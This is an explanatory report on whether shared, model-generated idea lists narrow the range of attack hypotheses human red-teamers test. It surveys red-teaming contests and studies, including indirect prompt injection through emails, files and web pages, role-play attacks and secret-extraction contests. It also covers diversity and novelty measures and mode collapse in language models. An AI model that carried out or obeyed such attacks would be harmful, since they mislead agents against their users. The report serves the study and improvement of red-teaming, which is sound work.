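# Do shared AI-generated idea lists narrow what human red-teamers think to test?

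## What red-teamers look for and how shared idea lists reach them

Red-teaming is the practice of probing a system for failures so that its makers can fix them. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security adopted it later, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In this report, the system is mainly an AI system, most often a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It answers questions, writes code and, when connected to other software, acts on a user's behalf. A red-teamer tries to get such a system to reveal a secret, state a falsehood, insult someone or take a harmful action before a customer or a criminal does.

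Red-teamers need ideas for what to test. A language model can list some in seconds, and a team leader can give the same list to twenty testers as easily as to one. The question is whether a team that starts from such a list considers fewer kinds of failure than its members would have thought of on their own.

### From a guess to a test

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and end users as red-teamers. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the teams were handpicked specialists, crowds, or language models set to attack themselves. The specialists had fairly open-ended assignments, while the crowds had time limits.

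Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed red-teamers in China and found four linked steps in their work: hypothesising the risks, designing a test strategy, running the tests and proposing repairs. An idea list affects the first step. An attack hypothesis is a tester's guess that a certain kind of input or situation will make the system fail in a certain way, such as "A maths tutor will accept a wrong answer if the pupil sounds sure of it." Testers form these hypotheses before they type anything, and they test only what they have hypothesised.

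Testers usually don't write down their hypotheses, but an early exercise at the AI company Anthropic was an exception. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly, and asked each of them to write a short description of their plan before starting. The worker then talked to the assistant for about four turns, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The researchers wanted the descriptions to encourage creativity and keep each attack to one topic, but the descriptions are also close to the data needed to measure a team's range of ideas.

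Exercises differ in whether testers choose which failures to look for or only how to cause them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, in which participants competed for a share of $171,800 by inducing harmful behaviours. The organisers specified the behaviours, so participants only had to find ways to induce them. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, participants also had to choose which flaws to look for. A winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* that the organisers wanted flaws not captured by the model card, a document describing what a model is supposed to do well. A shared list can therefore suggest which failures to look for, how to cause them, or both, and it can influence testers more when the exercise specifies less.

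### What makes a list shared

Model-written ideas can reach a tester in several ways. The organiser may put them in the briefing. People wrote most of the briefings on record. Ganguli and colleagues showed their crowdworkers a short list of example topics. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Organisers could distribute a model-written list in the same way. The testing software may also show model-written suggestions beside the box where the tester types. Feffer and colleagues cover this possibility in a question bank for organisers, who should state which automated tools, including AI, support an exercise and how the testers will use them.

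A tester may also ask a chatbot directly. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) cites a user study of 92 people in which the researchers found enough of this to give AI-assisted prompt design its own category. One tester's habit can also spread to a whole team. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees used ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation into many variants, then proposed the method to the team, and everyone adopted it. Because the method multiplies examples of one idea, this case shows how a practice spreads but offers little evidence about hypotheses. Other teams may not work this way, since 11 of the 15 red-teamers in the main interviews had high hopes for automated tools but refrained from using the ones available.

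A shared list is one set of model-generated hypotheses shown to every member of a team, through any channel. A chatbot's answer to one tester is a private list until that tester pastes it into the team's chat. If five testers separately ask the same model the same question and get largely the same answers, the team effectively has a shared list.

### The question, stated exactly

A shared idea list can move individual range and pooled range in opposite directions. Individual range is the number of different kinds of hypothesis one tester considers, and pooled range is the number the whole team considers, counting duplicates once. If tester $i$ considers the set of kinds $H_i$, the individual range is $|H_i|$ and the pooled range of $n$ testers is $|H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_n|$. Narrowing means that either range is smaller than it would have been for the same people without the list.

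In an invented team of five, each member working without a list thinks of six kinds of problem, two that occur to everybody and four that occur to nobody else. Together they cover 2 + (5 × 4) = 22 kinds. All five then get the same list of eight kinds, which includes the two shared ones and none of the individual ones. If each member considers everything on the list and then has the energy for just one individual idea, each covers nine kinds instead of six and would truthfully report that the list helped. But the team as a whole now covers only 8 + 5 = 13 kinds.

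The outcome depends on how many of their own ideas team members keep. If each member keeps two, the team reaches 18 kinds and is still behind, but if each keeps three, it reaches 23 and is ahead. So we cannot answer the question by measuring only individuals.

Pooled range is also only a stand-in for coverage, which is what a developer wants. Coverage is the share of the system's real failure types that the team's hypotheses reach, or $|(H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_n) \cap F| \, / \, |F|$, where $F$ is the set of real failure types. Teams red-team because nobody knows $F$ in advance. Coverage can rise while pooled range falls, if the lost ideas matched no real failures and the list contained one that everyone had overlooked. Narrowing is therefore a warning sign, but whether it does harm depends on which ideas disappear.

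A fair test needs several comparisons, with the same time allowed in each, because reading a list uses up minutes that a tester could have spent thinking:

- **No list.** This shows whether the shared list narrows anything at all.
- **A shared list written by people.** If it narrows the team just as much, the model's authorship is not to blame.
- **A different model-written list for each person.** If pooled range recovers, the trouble came from the sharing. If it does not, reading suggestions may be enough to crowd out people's own ideas, or the lists may have been too alike.

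No experiment has yet put red-teamers through all of these conditions, so most of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring tasks.

### How far unaided testers already converge

How much a shared list can narrow testing depends on how varied testers' ideas are without it. If they already think of the same few ideas, the list can't reduce that variety much and might even add to it.

In Ganguli and colleagues' data, attacks clustered around certain topics. Reviewers gave each of 1,000 attacks, sampled from 38,961, up to two of 20 topic labels. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Some workers reused one template and changed a word or two each time, which makes sense for people whose earnings depend on finishing tasks quickly. The workers had also seen the example topics, so they were not entirely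 unaided. Feffer and colleagues report that testers short of time kept returning to risk areas where harmful output was easy to produce, but their example is this same exercise, so it isn't additional evidence.

In HackAPrompt, a public contest in 2023, over 2,800 participants wrote more than 600,000 prompts to make a model produce a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, catalogued 29 techniques and had the language model GPT-4 classify 1,000 of the prompts. Almost every one contained a simple or compound instruction, but this is weak evidence of convergence because the paper defines a compound instruction as any prompt that gives the model two or more instructions, which is broad enough to cover nearly anything. GPT-4's labels also matched the researchers' own only about 75% of the time, and *Summon a Demon and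 Bind it* raises the concern that such a fixed goal may itself have shaped participants' strategies.

Counts of attempts also mostly reflect a few enthusiasts. About 80% of the attacks in the Anthropic exercise came from about 15% of the workers. On Crucible, an online platform for AI security challenges, the median user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698, according to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). This affects how to read the results of a 2024 contest where 65 teams tried to extract secrets from defended models. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that only 4.6% of conversations had a distinct opening, judged by the first 20 characters, and only 30% had a distinct first message. But both percentages fall when one team reuses its favourite opening on every defence, as well as when many teams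 independently choose the same one.

DEF CON's 2023 event had more participants, with 2,244 people holding over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and story-writing among the most successful strategies but does not include how often people used them. Success also varied widely by topic, with 76% of submissions on faulty maths succeeding, compared with 45% on legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. These differences in success give testers a reason to converge on the same strategies and topics, but they do not show that testers did so.

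The best evidence on the other side comes from a contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead AI agents through the emails, files and web pages the agents read. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, then looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in several scenarios. They found five such groups and suggest that participants may have converged on similar templates because they knew the same techniques. Their data fit that explanation poorly, because four of the groups each came entirely from one person, and only the fifth, with nine contributors, came from more than one.

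Unaided testers probably overlap a good deal in what they try most often, but some of the most productive ideas come from individuals. Measuring the testers' pooled range would require comparing the kinds of test each person tried with the kinds the whole group tried, and these figures don't include that comparison.

Background explains part of the variety in what red-teamers test. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) followed 20 Korean students and graduates of regional universities as they probed chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves. The researchers gave them a card with six strategy hints, and most kept it open as they worked. Seventeen of the 20 used role-play, which was on the card. The study had no group working without the card, so it can't show whether the hint or ordinary habit produced that agreement. Participants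 drew the content of their tests from their own lives. One, a private tutor, built a scenario from what senior colleagues had said about parents who hire only graduates of prestigious universities. The researchers also had to add a strategy that was missing from the card but that seven participants had used.

The choice of testers can remove that kind of variety before anyone sees a list. *STAR* (2024) points out that red teams have been demographically skewed and have worked mostly in English, which can leave risks to other communities undetected. Singapore's government co-organised a red-teaming event in November 2024 because existing efforts were mostly Western-focused, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Closeness to the developers narrows ideas too. An interviewee told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how a model was trained lean towards the faults its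 training suggests and become less creative. Written instructions also "implicitly bound the harms an exercise can surface", according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a review of 228 exercises and methods by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026).

### Why a missed kind costs more than a missed example

Once a team has found one example of a failure, finding more like it is comparatively easy. Developers can search for similar cases, and a language model can rewrite the example in many ways. If nobody has thought of a kind of failure, there is no example to start from. The usual statistics won't reveal it either, because the attack success rate is only the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. The same reasoning applies to automated attackers, and *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) observes that a narrow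 set of attacks reduces coverage.

The Gray Swan contest suggests how much red-teamers could miss by working from a shared list. One template, with only minor changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant supplied every version of it. If that person had spent the contest working through someone else's list, the organisers might never have seen the template, which would have mattered far more than missing one more variant of it.

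A gap in what red-teamers test can also carry over into safety training that uses their data. Ganguli and colleagues used their crowdworkers' conversations to train a model that scores harmlessness, then trained an assistant to score well on it. When their own staff informally tested the assistant, they found that asking it to play a malevolent character worked as an attack. Attacks of that type were missing from the dataset. This weakness is what one would expect if the gap in the data had caused it, but the paper does not show that it did.

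The same dataset contains no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although part of their training data was code. A list would probably have helped here. The researchers say they could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions but chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They add that it is unclear how to balance guidance with creativity.

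## Measuring the range and novelty of attack hypotheses

To find out whether a list narrowed a team's ideas, a researcher has to measure the range of the team's written hypotheses, and two reasonable measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders. This is partly because "range" covers three properties: how many kinds of hypothesis a set contains (variety), how evenly the hypotheses spread over those kinds (balance), and how different the kinds are from one another (disparity). In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections that differed in one of these properties at a time, and no measure responded to one property alone. Variety matters most for red-teaming, because missing a kind of attack is worse than missing an example.

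### Counting kinds

The simplest measure is the number of categories the hypotheses fall into. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports how many of six threat categories an automated attacker reached. This score is easy to understand, but it doesn't increase when an attacker finds a kind of threat outside the six categories.

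The count also depends on how finely the sorter draws the categories. Suppose one tester guesses that a maths tutor will accept a wrong answer if the pupil sounds sure of it, and another guesses that it will accept one if the pupil claims to be a professor. Those could be two kinds of hypothesis or one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) suggests putting two failures in the same group if the same mitigation applies to both. This rule suits a developer, who wants to know how many different repairs to make. It is harder to apply to hypotheses, because the sorter has to guess the repair for a failure that may not exist.

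A plain count also ignores balance. Twenty hypotheses spread evenly over five categories and twenty hypotheses split 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 both score 5, although the second team has put most of its thinking into one idea. Shannon entropy separates them. If $p_k$ is the share of hypotheses in category $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

The even split has an entropy of $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In the lopsided split, the large category contributes 0.26 bits and the four small ones together contribute 0.86, totaling 1.12. Entropy is easier to picture as an effective number of categories, $2^H$, which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. The even split has 5 effective categories and the lopsided one has about 2.2.

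The Gini–Simpson index, a close relative of entropy, is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, the chance that two hypotheses drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports both entropy and Gini–Simpson for the vulnerabilities an automated red-teamer confirmed, and describes entropy as heavily penalising the omission of rare categories. This is true only in comparison with Gini–Simpson. If the lopsided team replaces one of its four lone ideas with a seventeenth version of the common one, the count of categories falls by 20%, the effective number from entropy by 17%, and the effective number from Gini–Simpson, $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, by 11%. In a pool of 100 split 96, 1, 1, 1, 1, the same change still lowers the count by 20% but the entropy-based number by only about 5%. A team worried about missing whole categories should therefore report the count alongside entropy.

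Entropy also tends to come out too low when calculated directly from a small pool, such as twenty hypotheses, because kinds that exist but haven't turned up yet add nothing to the sum. *SENECA* (2026) compares several corrections using samples of 10 to 50 insects from collections whose full species counts are known. A small red team would produce about that many hypotheses.

### Distances between texts

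Embeddings let a researcher skip the categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. The usual distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance between hypotheses $i$ and $j$, the mean pairwise distance of $n$ hypotheses is

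$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij} .$$

This is the most common embedding measure, and Su and colleagues advise against it. It ranked collections fairly well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking fell by roughly half on sentences from Wikipedia. Its performance also varied with the embedding model.

Mean pairwise distance also levels off as variety grows (Friedman and Dieng, 2022, *The Vendi Score*). If an ideal embedding placed hypotheses of the same kind at distance 0 and hypotheses of different kinds at distance 1, twenty hypotheses spread evenly over five kinds would have a mean distance of 0.84. The mean would be 0.95 with ten kinds and 1 with twenty, so doubling the number of kinds from ten to twenty would add only 0.05.

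*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined claims that language models all give similar answers and found that different ideas answering the same prompt had a median embedding similarity of about 0.7. Attack hypotheses about one chatbot also share a topic and a format, so a low mean distance between them isn't evidence of convergence until someone has measured the distance between clearly different hypotheses.

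Another measure is the mean distance of the hypotheses from their centroid, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(e_i, \mu)$, where the centroid $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$ is the average of all the embeddings. If the embeddings all have length one and the distance is cosine distance, this score equals $1 - \lVert\mu\rVert$, and the mean pairwise distance also depends only on $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and $n$. The two measures therefore rank pools of equal size identically, so agreement between them is not extra evidence.

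The centroid is still useful for showing where a group's ideas lie. A list could move a whole team's ideas into a new region without changing how widely they spread, and comparing the centroids of two groups would reveal that. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) used centroids in both ways to compare people paid for novel failures with people paid for harmful ones.

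### Novelty and the nearest neighbour

Range belongs to a pool, while novelty belongs to a single hypothesis. The usual formula takes the distance from the new hypothesis $x$ to the closest item in a reference pool $P$:

$$\nu(x) = \min_{y \in P} d(x, y) .$$

Rehse and colleagues scored chatbot replies this way as their testers elicited them, using all earlier replies as the pool. If the conversation so far has been about politics, a reply about sport scores high.

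The weakness is that the pool keeps growing. A new item can lower the minimum distance for later hypotheses but can never raise it, so the fiftieth idea will tend to score lower than the fifth even if the testers are just as inventive. A group that writes more will also look less novel towards the end. To deal with this, Rehse and colleagues compared the groups by repeatedly shuffling the group labels, which avoids the usual assumptions about how the scores are distributed. They also repeated the comparison on only the last 5, 10 and 15% of replies, when one more reply hardly changes the pool, and ran a regression that included each reply's position in the sequence.

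A fixed pool avoids the problem. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* measures novelty against a fixed set of known starting prompts and published attack patterns. In a study of shared lists, the pool should include the list, and the researcher should score both groups against that pool. A copied item then gets a novelty of 0, and the results from the group that never saw the list show how often people reach the same ideas unprompted.

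The Chamfer distance measures range by averaging each hypothesis's distance to its nearest neighbour in the pool. Su and colleagues recommend it for measuring variety, but their collections held 10,000 sentences from many different articles, and a team copying from a list produces a very different pool. A hypothesis with an exact duplicate adds 0 to the average. With the ideal embedding, the even split over five kinds scores 0 because every hypothesis has three duplicates. The lopsided split scores 0.20 because its four lone hypotheses have none, so the measure ranks it as more varied than the even split.

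### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to combine the effective number from entropy with the similarities from embeddings. The calculation starts with a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair of hypotheses, with 1 for each hypothesis paired with itself. Dividing the table by $n$ and finding its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ gives a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They behave like the category shares $p_k$, except that nobody had to draw the categories. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

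$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is $n$ if all $n$ hypotheses are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. When similarity is always 0 or 1, and hypotheses of the same kind are the similar ones, the eigenvalues are the category shares, so the score is 5 for the even split and 2.2 for the lopsided split. Doubling the number of equally common kinds doubles the score, and exact copies do not cause the problems they cause for the Chamfer distance.

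| Measure, with an ideal embedding | Split 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Split 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Ten kinds, two each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 2.32 | 1.12 | 3.32 |
| Effective number, or Vendi score | 5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Mean distance from the centroid | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

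In practice, similarities fall between 0 and 1, so the Vendi score may not equal the number of distinct ideas. If twenty hypotheses all differ in kind but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the level typical of different answers to one prompt, then one eigenvalue is 0.715, the other nineteen are 0.015 each, and the score is 4.2. Reporting that the team had "about four distinct ideas" would understate the number by a factor of five.

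*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) shows how much a diversity score depends on the way a researcher measures similarity. A set of 73 websites had a Vendi score of 12.0 under a version of the formula that gives rare items less weight. Sorting the same sites into six design archetypes gave an effective number of 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula, and cropping the page images before comparing them raised the Vendi score to as much as 16.3. The paper also warns against calculating the margin of error by resampling the pool with replacement, a common method, because it creates duplicates that lower the score.

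*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of scores that differ in how much rare items count. The absolute value of any of these scores means little, so each is best used to compare two pools of the same size, scored with the same embedding model.

### Sorting by hand

The oldest method is to have people read every hypothesis, group those that express the same idea, and count the groups. The other measures are meant to approximate this result with less work, but they don't always succeed. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of training a model to write attacks. One method seemed to produce highly diverse attacks by their metrics, but when they read the attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye".

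Hand sorting is slow, and two sorters may disagree about where one idea ends and the next begins. One way to measure their agreement is to count the pairs of hypotheses that both sorters call the same idea or both call different. Twenty hypotheses make 190 pairs. If one sorter makes five groups of four and the other calls all twenty hypotheses different, they still agree on 160 pairs, or 84%, because most pairs are different under any reasonable sorting. The agreement figure therefore has to account for agreement expected by chance. The sorters also shouldn't know which team saw the list, since expecting that team to copy from it could influence how they sort.

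A language model can do the sorting instead. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* describes a check in which GPT-5.6 Sol grouped failures by the mitigation they needed. Schaeffer and colleagues object to using models to judge the similarity of model-written text, because models prefer writing that resembles their own. The objection is stronger in a study of shared lists, because one team's hypotheses would contain far more model-written phrasing than the other's. Having people sort a small sample would at least show whether the model makes more mistakes with one team's hypotheses than with the other's.

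### How scores go wrong

Text length affects embedding distance regardless of the ideas expressed. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacking model could raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, so they penalized length. In Tava (2026), *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, longer attacks instead lay closer together, and part of an apparent loss of diversity disappeared when attacks were matched by length. People who copy from a model's list may well write longer and more polished sentences than people who write down their own ideas. Asking everyone for one sentence of similar length would remove most of this difference before the analysis.

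Wording can vary while the idea stays the same. The Chinese red team that had ChatGPT rewrite one piece of misinformation many times would score well on any measure of vocabulary diversity. Filters for near-copies catch only some of these reworded attacks. Tava counts two attacks as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeds 0.95, but notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below that threshold.

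The opposite error is also possible, where different ideas score as similar because they share words. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, measured diversity as one minus Self-BLEU, a score for how much wording a set of texts shares. When they had a model rewrite prompts in the character of a political strategist, diversity fell from 0.592 to 0.553, while the prompts' distance from their starting points stayed about the same. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to the character's vocabulary. A shared list could also lower a team's diversity score by giving members the same terms for different ideas of their own.

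Embeddings also mix up what an attack is for and how it works. Two requests for a satirical article can target different groups but use the same trick. Beutel and colleagues separated the two by finding the directions in the embedding that correspond to the attackers' goals, removing them, and measuring the distance in what was left. Two versions of their attacking model both scored 0.20 for overall diversity, but 0.50 and 0.62 for diversity of style. The second version's higher style score is unsurprising because it had been trained on that measure, but the overall score did not reflect the difference. A shared list can influence both goals and methods, so a study needs a separate score for each. *ASPIRE* does this with categories, sorting every confirmed vulnerability by its consequence, the method used and where the attack text was hidden.

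Varied prompts may still expose a single failure. When Rehse and colleagues paid people for novelty, the testers' messages became more diverse but the chatbot's replies showed no consistent change. Scoring only the messages would have suggested wider testing, although a developer reading the replies might have found nothing new to fix. Scoring only the replies misses good hypotheses that a well-defended system blocks. Messages are therefore better for measuring what people thought of, and confirmed failures for measuring coverage.

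Averages per person hide overlap between people. In the invented team of five, the list raised the average individual range from six kinds to nine, while the pooled range fell from 22 to 13. Ecologists express this overlap by dividing the pooled figure by the average individual one. The result is 1 if everybody has the same ideas and 5 if nobody in a team of five overlaps with anybody else. Here it falls from 3.7 to 1.4, so the five testers with the list contribute about as much variety as one and a half testers with no ideas in common. Schaeffer and colleagues report diversity within each model, between models and in the whole pool, and the same breakdown works for people.

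Larger pools tend to contain more kinds of hypotheses, so a fair comparison also requires pools of equal size. The invented team wrote 30 hypotheses without the list and considered 45 with it, counting repeats. Random draws of 30 from the 45 would contain about 11 kinds on average, so the narrowing is slightly worse than it appears in the raw figures.

### Estimating the kinds nobody has proposed

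All these measures describe the hypotheses a team has, but a developer would also like to know how many kinds the team has missed. Ecologists face the same question when they count species in a forest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software testing, treating each test input as an individual insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all, but few are likely to remain once every species has turned up repeatedly.

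The Chao1 estimate turns this into a number. With $S$ as the number of kinds seen, $f_1$ as the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ as the number seen exactly twice, the estimated total is

$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} .$$

Suppose a team working without a list proposes 30 kinds of attack, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The estimated total is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so the team has found 71% of the kinds and about 12 remain. A second team works on the same system from a shared list and proposes 25 kinds, 3 of them once and 9 of them twice. Its estimated total is 25 + 9/18 = 25.5, which is less than the 30 kinds the first team has already proposed. If the second team relied on this estimate, it would conclude that it had found 98% of the kinds and could stop.

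The list causes this error by producing duplicates. An idea that might have come from only one tester now comes from several who read it on the list, which moves kinds from $f_1$ to $f_2$ or higher counts. The individual ideas that would have filled $f_1$ never get written down. Both changes lower the estimate of what is missing without any change in how many kinds of failure the system has.

A related formula, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next hypothesis will be of a new kind. It is $f_1/n$, the share of hypotheses that are the only one of their kind. In the invented team of five, 20 of the 30 hypotheses written without the list are one of a kind, which gives 67%. With the list it is 5 of 45, or 11%. The team appears to be six times closer to running out of ideas after covering nine fewer kinds. (Chao1 can't be calculated for either version of this team, because no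 kind has exactly two proposers and the formula would divide by zero.)

Böhme states the assumptions that a shared list violates. An estimate holds only for the part of the input space that the testing tool can reach, just as a light trap may never catch insects that ignore light. A team working from one list has the same limitation, however many people are on it. The formulas also assume that the chance of meeting each species stays roughly constant during the search. In one of Böhme's examples, a testing program that adapts to its own discoveries broke this assumption. After ten minutes it had run 70.5% of the statements in an image-processing library, and the forecast for fifteen minutes was 71.7%. The true figure was 83.3%, because the program had changed how it searched. Most of the other forecasts in that example were within one percentage point, so the method works well when the search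 is steady. Handing out a list halfway through an exercise changes the search in a similarly sudden way.

Even without a shared list, the estimates are rough for a group as small as most red teams. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) notes that the Good–Turing estimate, although unbiased, varies widely between samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) compares estimators on fifteen answers from a language model to one question. It finds that Chao1-type figures exceed the number of new kinds that further sampling turns up, partly because they estimate the total number of kinds rather than what the next few samples will contain.

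A team can still use these estimates if testers write down their own hypotheses before anyone opens the list, and only those hypotheses are counted. Each kind of hypothesis should count once per tester, so that one person repeating an idea doesn't make it look common. If the estimate drops sharply when hypotheses written after reading the list are added, the most likely explanation is that testers copied from the list.

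## How varied model-generated lists are

A model-written list can add only the kinds of hypothesis the model produces, so the variety of the model's output limits what a team can gain. Researchers have measured that variety mostly on creative requests, such as metaphors and product ideas, and less often on attacks.

### Why a model repeats itself

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, drawing one, and repeating. A complete answer is therefore one draw from a distribution over possible answers, and a new conversation with the same prompt draws from that distribution again. The new conversation usually has no record of the old one, so nothing steers the model away from an idea it has already given. Lennart Meincke, who studies AI brainstorming at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that repeated sessions produce fewer distinct ideas "because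 they all come from the same underlying distribution".

Repeated requests are most likely to miss rare ideas. If one kind of hypothesis makes up 1% of a model's answers, 20 separate requests have an 18% chance of producing it at least once, and even 100 requests have a 63% chance.

Training can make rare ideas even rarer. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually adjust it using people's judgements of which answer is better, a step called preference training. According to research summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), these people tend to favour answers the model was already likely to give before this step, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more judgements does not remove this bias.

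A common form of preference training aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the unadjusted model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the score learned from people's judgements, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If all the answers are equally good but the score includes a bonus for typical ones, $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$, the result is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = \beta$, training squares the original probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

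Suppose an unadjusted model has five hypotheses, with probabilities of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 62, 15, 15, 4 and 4%. The effective number of hypotheses falls from 4.4 to 3.1, and the chance that 20 requests produce a given one of the two rarest falls from 88% to 54%. The model can still produce all five, but a team is less likely to see them all.

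*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment that compared stages of training. Answers stayed diverse when the model learned to imitate examples, then became less diverse during preference training. Afterwards, for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a model should often give the same answer to a factual question, so the drop between stages is better evidence. Imitation can also cause repetition. Other researchers traced one recurring story pattern, involving a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in a model's later training data.

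Repetition is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that some models gave more varied answers than the collection they were supposed to match. A team leader therefore has to measure how varied a particular model's lists are.

### Similar answers from different models

A team could get a varied list by combining several companies' models if each model repeated itself in its own way. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, based on real chatbot conversations, from more than 70 models, 25 of which feature in the main results. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

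Some of the overlaps were word for word. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also wrote the same motto for a social media page, though this is less surprising because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Jiang and colleagues do not establish why models overlap, but they suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote.

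Similarity scores alone exaggerate the problem. Different ideas answering the same request have a similarity of about 0.7, as the previous section explained. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20 and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2, but they describe that range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

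The two papers also report different results for the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In data from 43 of the original models, rivers reached 90.2% and weaving only 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. The description of two groups was wrong, but the correction is hardly better for a team that asks for one idea at a time, because a single idea dominates even more.

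Asking for several ideas at once may produce more variety. In the newer data, 132 answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 distinct metaphors appeared only in those lists. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all the answers but 1.9 among the 617 that gave only one. If five people each received one of those single-metaphor answers, all five would get a river about 45% of the time. Most of the lists came from five models, so this isn't a controlled comparison of lists with single answers. The result does fit how models work, since the first nine items on a list are in the model's context when it writes the tenth, and it can avoid repeating them.

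Neither study has a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human group might also favour that comparison. The studies establish that models concentrate on a few answers, but they don't establish that red-teamers would do so less.

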